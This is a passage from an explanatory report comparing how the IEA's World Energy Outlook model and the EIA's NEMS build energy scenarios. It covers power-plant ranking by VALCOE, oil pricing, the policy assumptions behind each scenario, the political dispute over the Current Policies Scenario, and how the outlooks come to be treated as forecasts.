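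As a result, even the parts of the model that respond to cost don't produce the cheapest possible energy system. The IEA acknowledges this, arguing that a pure least-cost calculation would miss public acceptance, shortages of capital and limits on how fast industries can grow, and that a mix of technologies is safer if one of them disappoints. Those are good reasons, but they leave more to the judgement of the modellers, who have to decide how much to diversify rather than let the inputs determine the mix, as they would in a least-cost model.

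### Building and running power plants

Once the end-use modules have calculated electricity demand, the power module works out how much new capacity each region needs. Suppose a region's peak demand is 100 gigawatts. With a safety margin of 15%, it needs 115 gigawatts of reliable capacity. It has 112, but 3 retire during the year. Government policy adds 20 gigawatts of solar panels. The model counts only a share of these, the **capacity credit**, as reliably available at peak times. At a credit of 10%, the panels contribute 2 gigawatts. The region then has 111 gigawatts of reliable capacity and must build 4 more.

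The model retires existing plants according to their age unless government policy changes the schedule. Coal, gas and nuclear plants last 45 to 60 years, and solar and wind farms about 25. For most new plants the model compares costs, but nuclear additions depend on government policy. Renewables have their own submodule, which accounts for policy targets, cost and the amount of suitable land, wind or sunshine. It also includes market and grid constraints, which the IEA says matter most in the early years of a technology.

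To work out which plants run, the module splits the year into four segments by level of demand, from a baseload that lasts more than 5,944 hours to a peak that lasts less than 782. It subtracts from demand the expected output of wind, solar and plants that have to run anyway, then switches on the other plants in order of running cost, as NEMS does. Like the blocks in NEMS, the segments are too coarse to represent solar panels and batteries well, so the IEA checks the results with its hourly models. The newer hourly model minimises operating costs over all 8,760 hours of the year, taking into account batteries, hydropower reservoirs and customers who shift their demand, and can test the results against 30 years of historical weather.

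Grid operators sometimes switch off wind and solar farms when there is too much power, which is known as curtailment. Starting with its 2026 model, the IEA reports wind and solar generation after curtailment, whereas it previously reported what the plants could have generated. Projected solar generation can therefore fall from one edition to the next even if the IEA expects the same number of panels.

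#### Value-adjusted levelised cost

The model ranks new plants by their **value-adjusted levelised cost** (VALCOE). This starts from the ordinary levelised cost and corrects it for how useful the plant's electricity is. For plant type $x$,

$$\text{VALCOE}_x = \text{LCOE}_x + (\bar{E} - E_x) + (\bar{C} - C_x) + (\bar{F} - F_x)$$

Here LCOE is the levelised cost, and a bar marks the average over the whole power system. $E$ is **energy value**, the average market price during the hours when the plant generates. $C$ is **capacity value**, what the plant contributes to meeting peak demand. $F$ is **flexibility value**, what it contributes by changing its output quickly. The formula raises the total for plants that are less useful than average and lowers it for those that are more useful, and the plant with the lowest total is the most competitive.

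Capacity value comes from a second formula:

$$C_x = \frac{\text{capacity credit}_x \times K}{\text{capacity factor}_x \times 8.76}$$

$K$ is the yearly price of a kilowatt of reliable capacity, and the bottom line is the number of megawatt-hours that a kilowatt generates in a year. Take a region that already has a lot of solar power, and let $K$ be $60. Another solar farm has a capacity credit of 5% and a capacity factor of 20%, so its capacity value is $1.70 per megawatt-hour. A gas plant with a credit of 95% and a capacity factor of 50% gets $13. With invented but plausible figures for the rest, the comparison looks like this:

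| Dollars per megawatt-hour | Solar farm | Gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Levelised cost | 40 | 70 |
| Energy adjustment (average 50) | 50 − 35 = +15 | 50 − 58 = −8 |
| Capacity adjustment (average 10) | 10 − 1.7 = +8.3 | 10 − 13 = −3 |
| Flexibility adjustment (average 2) | 2 − 0 = +2 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| VALCOE | 65.3 | 57 |

The solar farm costs $30 less per megawatt-hour to build and run, but its VALCOE is about $8 higher. Most of the penalty comes from selling at midday, when other solar farms have already pushed the price down. In a region with little solar power, the midday price might be $52 and the capacity credit 30%. The same solar farm would then have a VALCOE of about $40, well below the competing plant's. So the model can add a lot of solar power in a region and then add it more slowly, even if the price of panels doesn't change.

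NEMS also accounts for what each plant saves the system, but its linear program calculates this as part of choosing the cheapest combination of plants, whereas the IEA estimates the value separately and adds it to the cost. The IEA's method is easier to follow, but parts of it are rough. It calculates energy value from hourly prices only for the United States, the European Union, China and India, and from the four segments everywhere else. It also keeps each technology's relative flexibility constant over time. VALCOE leaves out the cost of connecting plants to the grid and the cost of any pollution that isn't priced.

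The cost of capital is another input that affects the ranking. The IEA's *Techno-economic inputs* (2026) assumes that investors in large solar and onshore wind farms need a return of 4–7%, and investors in nuclear, coal and gas plants 8–9%. Spread over 25 years, each $1,000 of construction costs about $71 a year at 5% and $94 at 8%. These rates reflect market data and surveys for renewables, but the IEA uses a standard rate for the other plants. (They are before tax and exclude inflation, so they aren't directly comparable with the EIA's.)

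### How technologies get cheaper

As in NEMS, the cost of a new technology falls as the world builds more of it. The IEA assumes a learning rate for each technology and decade, and the model calculates how much is built. For some products, the model tracks the costs of different parts separately. The cells in a grid battery get cheaper as more batteries of any kind are made, mostly for electric cars, while the rest of its equipment gets cheaper only as more grid batteries are built. A scenario with more electric cars therefore also has cheaper storage for solar power.

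Since 2024, a separate model has added information on where factories can produce clean technologies and at what cost. The IEA's *Manufacturing and Trade Model Documentation* lists six supply chains: solar panels, wind turbines, electric cars, batteries, electrolysers and heat pumps. The IEA used this model's results to inform how much solar, wind and battery capacity the GEC Model adds in the WEO-2025.

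Technology costs differ little between the scenarios. In the WEO-2025, an electric car costs $19,500 to make in 2024. By 2050 the cost falls to $15,500 in the Current Policies Scenario (CPS), $15,100 in the Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS) and $14,700 in the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE). Grid batteries cost $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2035 in all three. The costs are close partly because, on a learning curve, each further reduction takes another doubling of cumulative deployment. The small gaps also suggest that cheaper technology explains only a small part of the large differences between the scenarios, which the IEA attributes mainly to policy assumptions.

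The IEA doesn't try to anticipate breakthroughs such as nuclear fusion. Its model includes only technologies that have at least reached the prototype stage. That's a cautious rule for a 25-year projection, but it's hard to see a better one, because nobody knows what a technology that doesn't exist yet will cost.

### Fuel supply and prices

Once the model has calculated demand for oil, gas and coal, it finds prices at which producers will meet it. For oil, it starts with existing fields, whose output shrinks every year. The IEA's study of about 6,500 oil fields past their peak found average declines of 2.7% a year for the very largest and more than 11.6% for small ones. New projects must fill the gap, and the model ranks them by **net present value**, a project's expected income minus its costs and taxes, with later years discounted. It develops the most profitable ones first, within limits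 on how fast each country can expand.

If the projects can't fill the gap within those limits, the price has to rise. Suppose that existing fields produce 100 million barrels a day now and decline by 5% a year, to 60 million in ten years. At $70 a barrel, buyers want 100 million and new projects can add only 34 million, which leaves a shortfall of 6 million. At $80, new projects add 38 million and buyers want only 98 million, so supply matches demand and $80 becomes the price. In slides for a conference on energy and mathematics, the IEA (2024) describes oil and gas prices as endogenous, meaning that the model calculates them.

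The model treats gas similarly, but as a set of regional markets. Trade between them depends on pipelines, liquefied gas terminals and long-term contracts. The model fills these contracts first, and exporters then compete on cost.

Crude oil cost $79 a barrel in 2024. In the WEO-2025, the price rises to $106 by 2050 in the CPS but falls to $76 in STEPS and $25 in the NZE, all in 2024 dollars. Higher demand forces producers to use more expensive fields, so these prices depend mostly on how much oil each scenario uses, not on separate views about the oil market.

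The IEA describes how the model balances supply and demand in two slightly different ways. In one passage, the model repeats its calculation until the two match in each projected year. In another, it finds the balance "as a trend and not year-by-year", because yearly balancing would produce cycles of investment and price that hide the effects of policy. In either case, the published price paths are smooth. The model doesn't generate a price shock like the one in 2026, so the analysts have to add it by hand.

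The model adjusts these prices for transport costs, taxes, subsidies and any price on carbon dioxide to get what users pay. For electricity, it also adds grid costs and sets prices high enough for new power plants to recover their full costs. The end-use modules then recalculate demand with the new prices, and the loop repeats until it settles. The IEA then passes the emissions to two outside models, one that estimates global warming and one that estimates air pollution.

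### Exploratory and normative scenarios

The IEA uses its model to build two kinds of scenario. For an **exploratory** scenario, it sets the starting conditions, including policies, and calculates where they lead. For a **normative** scenario, it sets a goal and works out how to reach it. The CPS and STEPS are exploratory. The NZE is normative, and so is the Accelerating Clean Cooking and Electricity Services Scenario (ACCESS), in which everyone has electricity by 2035 and clean cooking by 2040.

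The household from the first section illustrates the difference. It saves $500 a month, so an exploratory calculation gives $60,000 after ten years. If it instead decides that it needs $84,000 by then, it has to save $700 a month, and it could find the extra $200 by spending less, earning more or moving somewhere cheaper. Similarly, many different energy systems could reach net-zero emissions in 2050, and the NZE describes one that the IEA considers practical.

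A simulation runs forwards in time, so it can't start in 2050 and solve backwards. The modellers presumably add policies and limits, run the model, check the emissions and adjust until the path fits the goal. The IEA describes the added policies as milestones "that would steer global energy systems to these outcomes". In some places it imposes the goal more directly, for example by setting a path for heavy industry's carbon dioxide emissions that the module has to follow.

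#### What the modellers set by hand

In an exploratory scenario, the most important choice is which policies count, and for the WEO-2026 the IEA considered policies up to August 2026. The modellers also decide what happens when a policy expires. According to the IEA's *Understanding GEC Model scenarios* (2026), an expired policy stays expired in the CPS, while STEPS extends it at a similar pace. The modellers must also choose how fast new technologies can spread. The IEA describes the CPS as "generally cautious" on this and says it tends to show slower growth than in recent years. Because the CPS and STEPS differ in more than their lists of policies, the gap between them isn't a clean measure of what the extra policies achieve.

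STEPS doesn't assume that governments meet all their targets. IEA analysts assess whether markets, infrastructure and finance would allow them to, and adjust the timing accordingly. This is sensible, since governments often miss targets, but it means that a key input is an expert judgement about what is likely, which makes STEPS look more like a forecast than the word "scenario" suggests.

In the NZE, the modellers set the goal and much of what makes it achievable. In the WEO-2025 version, the price of carbon dioxide in rich countries rises to $250 a tonne by 2050. Bans, standards and targets also cut emissions, so this price can't be read as the cost of cutting the last tonne, though it could be in many other models. The modellers also set by hand how far people change their behaviour and how much hydrogen is burned in gas-fired plants. As the scenario reduces demand for oil, the price falls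 to $25 a barrel, which would make petrol so cheap that people might drive more. The IEA therefore raises fuel duty where necessary to keep pump prices at least as high as in STEPS.

The two modes overlap in practice. If a government has a credible target for wind power in 2030, the model builds towards it in STEPS, which adds a small normative element to an exploratory scenario. The NZE is normative, but it is still constrained by the cars, factories and power plants that exist today, and by costs that fall only as the world builds more.

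The modes also fail in different ways. If policies stay as STEPS assumes but emissions turn out much higher than it projects, something was wrong with the model or its other inputs. If the world misses the NZE path, that is little evidence against the model, because the IEA never claimed that the world would follow it. A normative scenario can fail if its path becomes impossible. The IEA has already had to change the NZE because emissions stayed high. The goal is still net zero in 2050, but with each year of high emissions, they must fall faster afterward to reach it. In the WEO-2026 version, warming peaks just below 1.7 °C and stays above 1.5 °C for several decades. It returns below 1.5 °C by 2100 only with widespread removal of carbon dioxide from the air, using technologies that nobody has yet proved at large scale.

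The WEO-2026 also has an Additional Response Case, which models what would happen if governments turned their statements about the Middle East conflict into policies. It projects forwards like the exploratory scenarios, but its starting assumptions are much more speculative.

### How the design compares with NEMS

| | NEMS | GEC Model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | United States, with a simpler treatment of world markets | World, in 29 demand regions |
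| Solution method | Modules run in turn until prices and quantities match; a linear program chooses power plants | Linked simulations exchange demand and prices until they balance; VALCOE ranks power plants; optimisation in a few modules |
| World oil price | Exogenous | Endogenous, different in each scenario |
| GDP | From S&P Global's model; varies in the growth cases; energy results can feed back into it | From the IMF, Oxford Economics and the Solow model; same in every scenario; no feedback |
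| Policy | Current law in the central case; many other cases vary growth, resources or technology costs | The main difference between scenarios |

These designs suit different questions. A reader can compare two AEO cases to see how faster economic growth would affect American energy use, but can't do this with the main WEO scenarios, because growth is the same in all of them. The WEO is the obvious choice for seeing how stronger climate policy would affect world oil demand.

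How each model treats GDP also affects its response to expensive energy. When the feedback in NEMS is switched on, high energy prices slow the economy, which reduces energy demand further. In the GEC Model, high prices can lead people to buy smaller cars or insulate their homes, but the world economy grows at the same rate whether oil costs $25 a barrel or $106.

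## Which policies does each scenario assume, and who decides?

The EIA assumes that current law stays as it is, and it tests other possibilities in side cases. The IEA publishes several scenarios, some of which include more policies than others, and its analysts judge which government plans are firm enough to include. Both methods involve more judgement than the scenario names suggest. The IEA is also in a political dispute with the United States, one of its main funders, over which scenarios to publish.

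### The EIA's current-law rule

For the AEO2026, current law means the laws and regulations in force in December 2025. According to the EIA's *Summary of Legislation and Regulations Included in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), the Counterfactual Baseline excludes proposed laws and rules, and any part of an enacted law that has no funding or no implementing regulations yet. The EIA assumes that a measure with an end date will expire on that date, even if Congress has repeatedly renewed it.

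The tax credit for rooftop solar panels is a good test of this rule. Under a 2016 law, the credit was due to end after 2021. A 2021 law moved the end to 2023, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 moved it to 2034, and the tax law of July 2025 brought it forward to the end of 2025. An analyst who applied the rule after each law would have used four different end dates, of which the first two turned out to be too early and the third too late.

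So the rule is a poor way to predict American energy law, but the EIA doesn't have to guess who will win elections, and anyone who wants to estimate the effect of a new law has a baseline that excludes the law. The EIA calls the assumptions of the Counterfactual Baseline an "experimental control" and warns that the case "should not be regarded as the most likely".

Even this rule leaves some decisions to the EIA's analysts. In July 2025 Congress cut the penalty for breaking the federal fuel economy standards to zero, so the EIA doesn't enforce them in any AEO2026 case, though they are still law. In January 2025 the President ordered a halt to permits and leases for offshore wind farms, which may conflict with state laws that require such farms. The EIA compromised by delaying the states' deadlines in its model and limiting the capacity they require. It left out the President's orders on coal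 and nuclear power because they had too little detail to model.

The EIA also left out the effect of the 2025 tariffs on the prices of solar panels and batteries, although its outside economic model captures some of the tariffs' general effects. This probably makes solar power and batteries look somewhat cheaper in the AEO2026 than they are.

### The vehicle emission standards

In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on emissions from new vehicles of model years 2027 to 2032. The limits tighten until 2032, and carmakers can meet them by selling more electric vehicles. The Counterfactual Baseline keeps these standards, and two of the side cases remove them:

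| | Standards kept | Standards removed |
|---|---|---|
| Electric share of new light-duty vehicles | About 53% by 2032, then steady | Rises slowly to about 20% by 2050 |
| Electric share of all light-duty vehicles on the road in 2050 | 40–46% | About 18% |
| Zero-emission share of freight trucks on the road in 2050 | 21–24% | About 5% |

Light-duty vehicles are cars, vans, SUVs and pickups. They stay on the road for about two decades, so a new technology's share of vehicles on the road lags well behind its share of sales.

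This one regulation affects much of the rest of the projection. In the Alternative Transportation case, which removes the vehicle rules and leaves other policies alone, Americans use 3 million more barrels of liquid fuel a day in 2050. Oil costs $95 a barrel instead of $87, and electricity sales are 9% lower. Exports of liquefied natural gas are 21% higher because expensive oil raises its world price and lower demand from power stations makes gas cheaper at home.

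Part of the gap between 46% and 18% comes from assumptions that the EIA's analysts chose, rather than from the model's calculation of what buyers would do. When the EIA removed the standards, it also changed its assumptions about which vehicles carmakers would offer and how fast charging stations would spread. Those changes are reasonable, since companies would plan differently under weaker rules.

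The standards have been under attack since before the AEO2026 came out. According to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group critical of the rules, the Trump administration is changing both the tailpipe and fuel economy standards. Changes made after December 2025 can't appear in the Baseline until the next AEO, which the EIA plans for 2027. For a reader who expects the administration to succeed, the Alternative Transportation case, with its 18%, is therefore the better starting point. The 46% remains valid as a projection under the rules of December 2025.

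### The other side cases

Three of the AEO2026's ten side cases change policy. One is Alternative Transportation, another is Alternative Electricity, which removes a 2024 EPA rule on carbon dioxide from power stations, and the third combines the two. Two more cases change economic growth. Another two raise or lower three assumptions by 50%: the oil and gas yield of each well, undiscovered resources in some areas, and the rate of technical progress. In the High Zero-carbon Technology Cost case, the cost of building low-carbon power plants stays at its 2025 level, while in the low-cost version it falls to 40% below the Baseline by 2050. The last, High Electricity Demand, assumes faster growth in data centres.

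The power station rule matters most for coal. With the rule, power stations' coal use falls from 388 million short tons in 2025 to almost nothing in 2050. Without it, their coal use falls to about 150 million short tons. Companies also build more new gas plants with the rule, about 430 gigawatts compared with about 365 without it. The rule limits new gas turbines to 40% of their maximum yearly output, so companies need more of them to meet the same demand.

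Geology affects projected oil production much more than any of these policies do. The United States produces 12.4 to 12.7 million barrels a day in 2050 in most cases, but 18.7 million in the high oil and gas supply case and 6.4 million in the low supply case.

None of the AEO2026 cases is designed to test the oil price by itself, an unfortunate gap in a year when war closed off much of the Gulf's oil. The price differs between cases, but only alongside changes in American supply or demand, so a reader can't use them to isolate the effect of a foreign supply shock on the United States.

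### The IEA's scenarios in WEO-2026

The IEA varies policy much more than the EIA does:

| Scenario or case | Policies the IEA counts | Editions |
|---|---|---|
| Current Policies Scenario (CPS) | Those in force in August 2026 | Up to WEO-2019, and again since WEO-2025 |
| Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS) | The same, plus concrete proposals and official strategies that the IEA finds credible | All recent editions |
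| Announced Pledges Scenario (APS) | Every climate pledge, in full and on time | WEO-2021 to WEO-2024 |
| Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE) | Whatever is necessary to reach the goal | Since WEO-2021 |
| Additional Response Case (ARC) | Responses to the 2026 crisis that governments have so far only talked about | WEO-2026 |

The CPS is the closest to the EIA's rule, but the IEA includes some recent changes in behaviour as well as laws, such as more people buying electric cars and rooftop solar panels since the war began. STEPS adds plans that governments made in response to the war. Indonesia, Korea and Thailand, for example, have new targets for clean electricity, and Brazil wants to use more biofuel.

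The two scenarios also differ in what happens after a policy's end date. The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) gives the example of Japan's fuel economy standard for new cars, which aims for about 4 litres per 100 kilometres in 2030. After that, new cars stay at that level in the CPS but keep improving in STEPS, to about 3 litres in 2050.

The EIA assumes that American vehicle standards stay at their 2032 level, and the CPS likewise assumes no further tightening of the Japanese standards. STEPS, by contrast, includes 20 years of tighter rules that the Japanese government hasn't adopted. The IEA describes this as strengthening policies "in line with the previous ambition". That assumption is probably a better guess for Japanese fuel economy than for American tax credits.

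The IEA left the APS out of its last two editions for different reasons. In 2025 it said that an update would give only a partial picture because many countries were late with their new climate pledges. In 2026 it chose to concentrate on announcements about the energy crisis. WEO-2026 analyses the newest pledges in a separate chapter, but none of its scenarios shows what would happen if governments kept all their climate promises. This leaves a large gap between STEPS, which doesn't assume that governments keep those promises, and the NZE, which goes beyond what most of them have promised.

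Peak warming in the NZE has risen from just below 1.6 °C in the WEO-2024 version to about 1.65 °C a year later and just below 1.7 °C now.

### Why the Hormuz shock barely moved the main scenarios

Evans reports that the main scenarios in WEO-2026 changed little from the year before, although Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, said on the day it came out that "the energy world will never be the same again". Renewables still become the world's largest source of energy in the early 2040s, as they did in the STEPS of WEO-2025. Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026), a summary of the IEA's press release, gives warming of 2.5 to 2.9 °C under stated and current policies, the same range as in WEO-2025.

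This stability is weak evidence that the shock will have little effect, because it follows largely from how the IEA defines the scenarios. A policy counts only if a government had adopted it, or at least developed it firmly, by August 2026. According to the IEA, most governments were still dealing with the immediate damage and hadn't had time to write long-term policy. The IEA also assumes that the strait will reopen by the end of 2027, which further limits the shock's effect in the scenarios.

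A crisis can change the scenarios faster than this. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the IEA projected a peak in demand for each fossil fuel under stated policies, which Evans describes as a dramatic change from the year before.

In 2026 the IEA put most of the possible response into the ARC scenario. *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, gives the main results. World oil demand in 2035 is 97 million barrels a day in the ARC and just over 101 million in STEPS. By 2050 it falls to 85 million in the ARC. Gas demand in the ARC is more than 300 billion cubic metres lower than in STEPS.

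The same report says that electric vehicles would displace more than 11 million barrels of oil a day in the ARC, but much of that would happen anyway. *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook*, an analysis by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, says that electric cars already cut demand by over 10 million barrels a day by 2035 in the STEPS of WEO-2025.

The Low Hormuz Case is a test of whether the world could manage without energy shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Headwaters Wire reports that in a case of prolonged risk to shipping, presumably this one, the oil that has to pass through the strait falls from 20 million barrels a day before the crisis to 8.5 million in 2030 and under 2 million in 2035.

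Neither case changes the outlook for fossil fuels much. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, finds only incremental reductions in demand in four of the IEA's five scenarios.

### How the choice of scenarios became political

From 2018, climate campaigners pressed the IEA to make a 1.5 °C pathway the central scenario of the WEO. They argued that governments and investors plan around the central scenario, so one with high emissions helps to bring those emissions about. The IEA defended its approach in *Understanding the World Energy Outlook scenarios* (2019), which described one key part of the agency's task as assessing "where the global energy system is heading", based on governments' plans.

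The campaigners got part of what they wanted when the IEA sketched a net-zero pathway in 2020 and made the NZE a full scenario in 2021. The IEA says it added the full scenario because the British hosts of that year's UN climate summit asked what the 1.5 °C goal would mean for energy.

The IEA also dropped the CPS in 2020. According to Evans, it said at the time that it was "difficult to imagine" such a path "prevailing in today's circumstances". In 2025 it said instead that it had stopped during the turmoil of the pandemic, and that there was "merit in revisiting" the scenario now that the pandemic and the energy crisis were over. The 2020 explanation is a judgement about what is likely, which is an awkward reason for removing a scenario if, as the IEA says, none of its scenarios is a forecast.

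The 2025 explanation does not mention the American government. Officials in the Trump administration had publicly criticised the IEA for months, and some Republicans said its projections of an early peak in oil and gas demand discouraged investment. The Institute for Energy Research credits Chris Wright, the US Energy Secretary, with the return of the CPS. It says he threatened to suspend the American contribution, which it puts at 18% of the IEA's funding. Evans puts the US share of the budget at 14%.

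Opponents of the change give much the same explanation for it. Follow This, a shareholder campaign group, says in the headline of *International Energy Agency reanimates fossil fuels growth scenario* (2025) that the IEA gave in to US pressure. The timing is consistent with this, but it doesn't prove that the IEA would have left the CPS out without that pressure.

The IEA gave the revived CPS prominence in WEO-2025 by placing it before STEPS in both the chapters and the data tables, although the text mentions STEPS slightly more often. The IEA also kept the NZE, and Energi Media's *IEA Puts ‘Poison on the Menu’ But Maintains Net-Zero Scenario* reports that it did so despite pressure from Trump. The United States was still an IEA member when WEO-2026 came out. The IEA's *The Current Policies Scenario* (2026), a web page for a chapter of that report, lists it as a member as of 19 November 2026.

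### Two readings of the Current Policies Scenario

In the WEO-2025 version of the CPS, oil demand in 2050 is 11% higher than it is now, and gas demand is 31% higher. In STEPS, oil demand peaks around 2030 and gas demand around 2035. An investor deciding whether to pay for a new oil field would therefore care a lot about which scenario is more accurate.

Supporters of the CPS regard it as the realistic path that had been missing. *The return of realism in global oil forecasts*, published by the National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA), an American think tank, makes this case. It is by Neil Atkinson, who used to run the IEA's oil division, and Adam Sieminski, who headed the EIA under President Obama. They say that recent editions relied on aspirations and promises, and they welcome a baseline "grounded in policies that are in operation". They worry that governments and investors will put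 money in the wrong places if they plan for a fall in oil demand that doesn't come.

The argument has some force, because governments do drop plans, and the United States reversed much of its energy policy in 2025. But the argument's supporters blur the difference between STEPS and the APS. The Institute for Energy Research says that the IEA based its projection of peak oil demand before 2030 on the APS. According to Evans, the IEA also projected that peak in STEPS, which doesn't assume that governments keep their climate pledges.

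Critics of the CPS say that it describes governments abandoning their plans while new technology stalls. Evans writes that in the WEO-2025 version, Japan and South Korea don't carry out their latest electricity plans, EU countries miss their dates for closing coal plants, and Brazil, Turkey and India don't start their planned carbon markets. A campaigner quoted by Energi Media calls the scenario "an unrealistic pathway where governments drag their energy policies backwards". ACCR, an Australian group that advises shareholders, calls the assumption about governments implausible in its *Investor bulletin IEA 2025 World Energy Outlook* and says that the CPS isn't a credible signal for investment. ACCR also compared editions of the CPS over time and found that new laws have kept adding downward pressure on fossil fuel use.

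Some of this criticism goes too far. The CPS doesn't repeal any law, so "backwards" is wrong for most countries. Renewables nearly triple by 2050 in the CPS and become the largest source of energy, although IISD says the deployment of clean technology "flatlines".

The IEA says the CPS is neither a forecast nor "business as usual". It argues that under business as usual, new technologies that are already spreading fast would continue to do so. In the CPS, they spread more slowly because the IEA assumes that grids, finance, public institutions or policy support fall short. The IEA also warns against reading higher energy demand in the CPS as a sign that people are better off. Cars and air conditioners are less efficient in this scenario, so the same service takes more energy, and slightly higher prices make people drive less.

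This account weakens the case that the CPS simply reflects existing law. The scenario's policy assumptions are fairly easy to check against current laws, but its pace of technological change is the IEA's own cautious judgement. Someone who distrusts the IEA's judgement in STEPS therefore has no obvious reason to trust it in the CPS.

Probability also gives a reason to doubt that either scenario is the most likely path. Suppose ten governments each have a plan that would save 100,000 barrels of oil a day, and each plan has a 60% chance of becoming law, independently of the others. A scenario that counts only enacted laws would show no savings, and one that counts all ten plans would show savings of 1 million barrels a day. The expected saving is 600,000 barrels a day. The chance that all ten plans fail is about 1 in 10,000, and the chance that all ten succeed is about 1 in 165. Real plans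 aren't independent, because a recession or a political shift can stop many of them at once, so both extremes are more likely than in this example. STEPS also discounts plans that the IEA doubts. Even so, a scenario in which no government adopts any new policy for 25 years is better used as a boundary than as a central estimate.

Scenarios based on current policy can project very different American car sales. In the WEO-2025 version of the CPS, according to Evans, electric cars never rise above their present low share of US sales. In the AEO2026's Counterfactual Baseline, they reach about 53% of sales by 2032. The EIA is the statistical agency of the same American government that had pressed the IEA for a scenario based on current policies. Both agencies worked from the policies of 2025, when the EPA's standards were still in force. The EIA applied the standards as written, while the IEA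 presumably expected them to be removed or assumed that other obstacles would hold sales back.

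## If the outlooks are not forecasts, why are they used as forecasts?

When readers find a figure such as the EIA's 53% implausible, both agencies reply that it isn't a forecast. That is accurate as a description of how they calculate the figure, but politicians, investors and journalists use the figures as forecasts, and the agencies' own leaders sometimes present them that way. Neither agency says how likely its scenarios are, so decision-makers must estimate the probabilities themselves, and many simply use the central case.

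### The disclaimers

The EIA calls the AEO2026 "not a set of predictions" and warns readers not to regard its central case as the most likely. It also renamed that case the "Counterfactual Baseline". Earlier editions called it the Reference case, which sounds like a standard figure to look up. The new name is probably a better warning than the disclaimer, because a counterfactual is something contrary to fact. Yet the EIA also lists "planners and decisionmakers" among the AEO's users, and most planners need to know what to expect.

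The IEA's disclaimer was already prominent in 2019. The foreword to that year's outlook describes it as "not, and has never been, a forecast", and Liam Denning, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, remarked on how high up the IEA had put this. That April, a group of investment funds, scientific institutions and think tanks had asked the agency for scenarios in line with the Paris climate agreement. The disclaimer helped the IEA answer them, because the choice of central scenario matters less if no scenario is a forecast.

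In April 2024 Fatih Birol gave the same reply to critics on the other side, two Republican lawmakers who had complained about the IEA's outlook for fossil fuels. In a letter that Axios (2024) obtained, he defended the projection that demand would peak this decade under stated policies, but added that none of the long-term scenarios should be considered a forecast.

The IEA repeats in WEO-2025 that none of its scenarios is a forecast. But *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, part of that edition, treats whatever happens in all of the scenarios as something the IEA can "assert with confidence about the future". Such an assertion is a forecast, even if the IEA does not call it one. For example, electricity demand grows in all of them, by about 40% by 2035 in the CPS and STEPS and by more than 50% in the NZE.

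Looking for results common to all the scenarios is a sensible way to find safer conclusions, because a result that holds under very different policies can't depend much on policy. But the scenarios all assume the same economic and population growth and come from the same model, so an error in those assumptions or in the model would affect every scenario.

### Predictions from inside the agencies

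In *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration*, DeCarolis, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) write that the EIA's outlooks must focus on "projecting realistic outcomes under a given set of scenario assumptions". Their working paper doesn't state official policy, but Joseph DeCarolis was head of the EIA at the time. This aim is consistent with the disclaimer that the outlooks are not forecasts, because the realism concerns how people and companies would respond to the assumptions, even if nobody expects those assumptions to hold.

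The aim commits the EIA to a claim that could be wrong, and the agency seems to accept this. Its *AEO2026 Release Presentation* (2026) plots every Reference case since AEO2005 against actual energy use, much as a weather service would check its forecasts.

Birol went much further in a Financial Times column of 12 September 2023, *Peak fossil fuel demand will happen this decade*. The newspaper may have chosen the headline, but Birol is nearly as firm in the text, where he writes that oil demand is "on course to peak before 2030" and that the growth of fossil fuels "is set to come to an end this decade".

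Birol does give the condition, which is that governments keep "today's policy settings". But he adds that the peaks would come "even without any new climate policies", and the only policy change he discusses is further tightening. A reader could reasonably conclude that the peaks were coming whatever governments did. He also draws a conclusion for investors, writing that the peaks "undercut the calls from some quarters to increase spending" and underline the financial risks of major new oil and gas projects. That follows only if the peaks are likely, which depends on whether the projection's assumptions will hold.

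Press reports quoted a more sweeping line from the same column. Semafor's *It's 'the beginning of the end' of fossil fuels, IEA projects* (2023) quotes Birol as writing "We are witnessing the beginning of the end of the fossil fuel era". A report by the news agency AFP in the Manila Bulletin, *IEA sees 'beginning of the end' of fossil fuel era* (2023), has the more careful "may be witnessing". At the launch of that year's outlook in October, Birol called the move to clean energy "unstoppable" and "not a question of 'if'", according to the World Economic Forum (2023).

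Other IEA officials are more careful, though not always. Days after WEO-2025 came out, Tim Gould, the agency's chief energy economist, said on a podcast of Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy that it was not the IEA's job "to tell people what the future is going to be". But he made a forecast in the same conversation. He pointed to plentiful oil and a coming wave of liquefied natural gas (LNG), and said the agency didn't see much tighter supplies of some key parts of the energy system "at least for the next few years". Less than five months later, war was disrupting oil and gas exports from the Gulf. Hardly anyone can forecast a war, so the disruption is little reason to doubt Gould's judgement.

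### Governments, companies and the press

The best-documented official use was to defend the Biden administration's early 2024 pause on approvals of new LNG exports. Axios reports that David Turk, a senior Energy Department official and former deputy head of the IEA, cited the agency's projection of fossil fuel demand.

In a report on the website of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, opponents of the IEA accused the administration of exploiting "biased" projections. They called the STEPS result a "forecast" and complained that the news media accepted it uncritically. They argued that no other credible "business as usual" scenario, including the EIA's, showed oil and gas demand peaking before 2030. So one side used an IEA projection as a forecast, and the other tried to refute it with an EIA projection, though both agencies say their projections are not forecasts.

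The choice of scenario matters a lot for decisions about LNG export projects. According to the IEA, companies around the world plan to start up 300 billion cubic metres of new yearly LNG export capacity by 2030. In the Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS) of WEO-2025, 65 billion cubic metres of the available supply goes unsold in 2030, while in the Current Policies Scenario (CPS) buyers take all the available supply.

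Companies keep most of their plans private, so their use of the outlooks is harder to document. A columnist for RealClearWire (2026) says that banks and companies used the old CPS to work out how many billions they had to invest. This is plausible, but the source is a critic's recollection, not a company document.

Headlines often leave out the conditions. Carbon Brief's headline for WEO-2022 was *Russia's war means fossil fuels will peak within five years, IEA says* (Evans, 2022). AFP wrote in 2023 that demand for the three fuels "is forecast to peak this decade". Evans included the condition in his headline for WEO-2025, writing that fossil fuel use will peak before 2030 "unless 'stated policies' are abandoned".

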